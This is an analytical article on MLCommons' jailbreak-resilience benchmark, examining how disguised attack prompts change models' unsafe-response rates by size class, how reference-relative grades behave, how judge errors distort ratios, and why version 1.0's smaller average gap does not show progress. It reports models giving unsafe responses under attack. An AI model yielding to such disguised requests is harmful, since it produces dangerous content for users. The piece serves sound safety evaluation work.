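The benchmark's average gain of 7.57 percentage points conceals very different results for individual models. MLCommons calls models with at most 31 billion parameters "accessible" and the rest "large". (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.)

| Models | Size class | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|
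| Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Accessible | About 21 points on average |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Large | 3.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 | Large | Negative |

The fifth large model, MiniMax M2.7, does not have a negative gap. Since the five models' gaps average about −0.5 points, the three negative gaps must average roughly −2 points or lower.

On average, the attacks raised the small models' unsafe-response rate by 21 points and slightly lowered the large models' rate, so the two size classes can be compared without choosing between absolute and relative gains. The small models were also less safe under attack. Their average rate after a 21-point rise must have been at least 21%. Since the average across all eight models was 18.65%, the large models averaged at most about 17%.

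Likewise, GPT-OSS 120B was more affected on every scale than the three models with negative gaps, although its 3.3-point gain is small and MLCommons gives no margin of error for it. To rank GPT-OSS against a particular small model, a reader would need both rates for each model. Maple and colleagues chart these rates, so the reader can check whether one model's range contains the other's.

It is much less certain that size explains the results. Maple and colleagues call the finding preliminary because they tested so few models. Size is also confounded with age, since Google's small model is from the Gemma 3 family and its large one is from the newer Gemma 4. Gemma 4 31B is close to the boundary between the size classes, and counting it as small would lower the small models' average gap from about 21 points to less than 16. A model that misunderstands the disguise can also produce a negative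 gap, so a negative gap doesn't prove that safeguards are strong.

#### How the grades work

The reference model in MLCommons' grades is the accessible model with the second-best baseline. The table shows what the grades would mean if the reference rate were 10%.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Rate of at most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Above 0.1%, up to 5% |
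| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | Between 5% and 15% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times, but below 3 | 15% to just under 30% |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 30% or more |

With this reference, A would fall from Very Good to Fair under attack, while B would be Poor both times. The change in grade makes A look more affected, although B's rate rose by 12 points more than A's, because Poor covers every rate from 30% to 100%. The grades are another increasing scale, but this one moves in steps and reaches its maximum at 30%.

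Every model receives one grade for plain requests and another for disguised ones. Maple and colleagues say that they apply the reference identically in both conditions so that the grades are directly comparable, which suggests that they divide both rates by the same number. The alternative would be to divide each model's attacked rate by the reference model's attacked rate. If the reference model's rate then rose from 10% to 30% under attack, the grade of a model that stayed at 10% would improve from Good to Very Good.

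Grades relative to a reference are also a poor measure of absolute safety. If every model, including the reference, gave unsafe responses to 60% of requests, all of them would be graded Good. If the reference rate fell from 10% to 5% in a later release, a model that stayed at 12% would drop from Good to Fair. Only Excellent keeps the same meaning regardless of how other models perform, because its threshold is a fixed rate.

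Maple and colleagues hope that dividing by the reference's rate will absorb some of the judge's errors. If the judge misses the same share of successes for the model and the reference, those misses cancel, but false positives still distort the ratio. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and mislabels 5% of failures as successes. A model with a true rate of 3% has a judged rate of 7.6%, and a reference with a true rate of 10% has a judged rate of 13.5%. The true ratio is 0.3, which would be Very Good, but the judged ratio is 0.56, which is Good.

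### Why the smaller gap in version 1.0 doesn't show progress

The average Resilience Gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. The choice of models alone could account for the fall. The three small models in version 1.0 have an average gap of about 21 points, slightly more than the old average, and the five large ones lower the overall average.

The average therefore depends heavily on how many models of each size are in the test. MLCommons aimed to test five large and five small models, but two of the ten became unavailable when the company hosting them changed what it offered. With the same average for each size, the gap would have been about 10 points if the test had included five models of each size, and about 13 if it had included three large models and five small ones.

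MLCommons ranks eligible models by their downloads over the previous month and takes at most one per developer in each size class, so the set of models will keep changing from release to release as popularity shifts. This is a reasonable way to describe the models people are downloading, but it means the average can change because different models have become popular.

Comparing the 21 points for small models with the old 19.8 doesn't show that small models got worse, either. The requests, attacks and judge also changed between the releases, and any of these changes could move the gap by more than a point.

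Even with an identical test, a smaller gap would not necessarily mean safer models, because the gap also shrinks when models get worse at refusing plain requests. For example, if attacks raised the unsafe-response rate from 10% to 30% one year and from 25% to 32% the next, the gap would fall from 20 points to 7, even though the models had become less safe both with and without an attack.

MLCommons could measure progress between the two sets of models by running the version 0.5 models through the version 1.0 test, with the same requests, attacks and judge, and comparing both the baseline and attacked rates. Old attacks would favour newer models whose developers had trained against them, so a fair test would also need attacks that neither set had been trained against.
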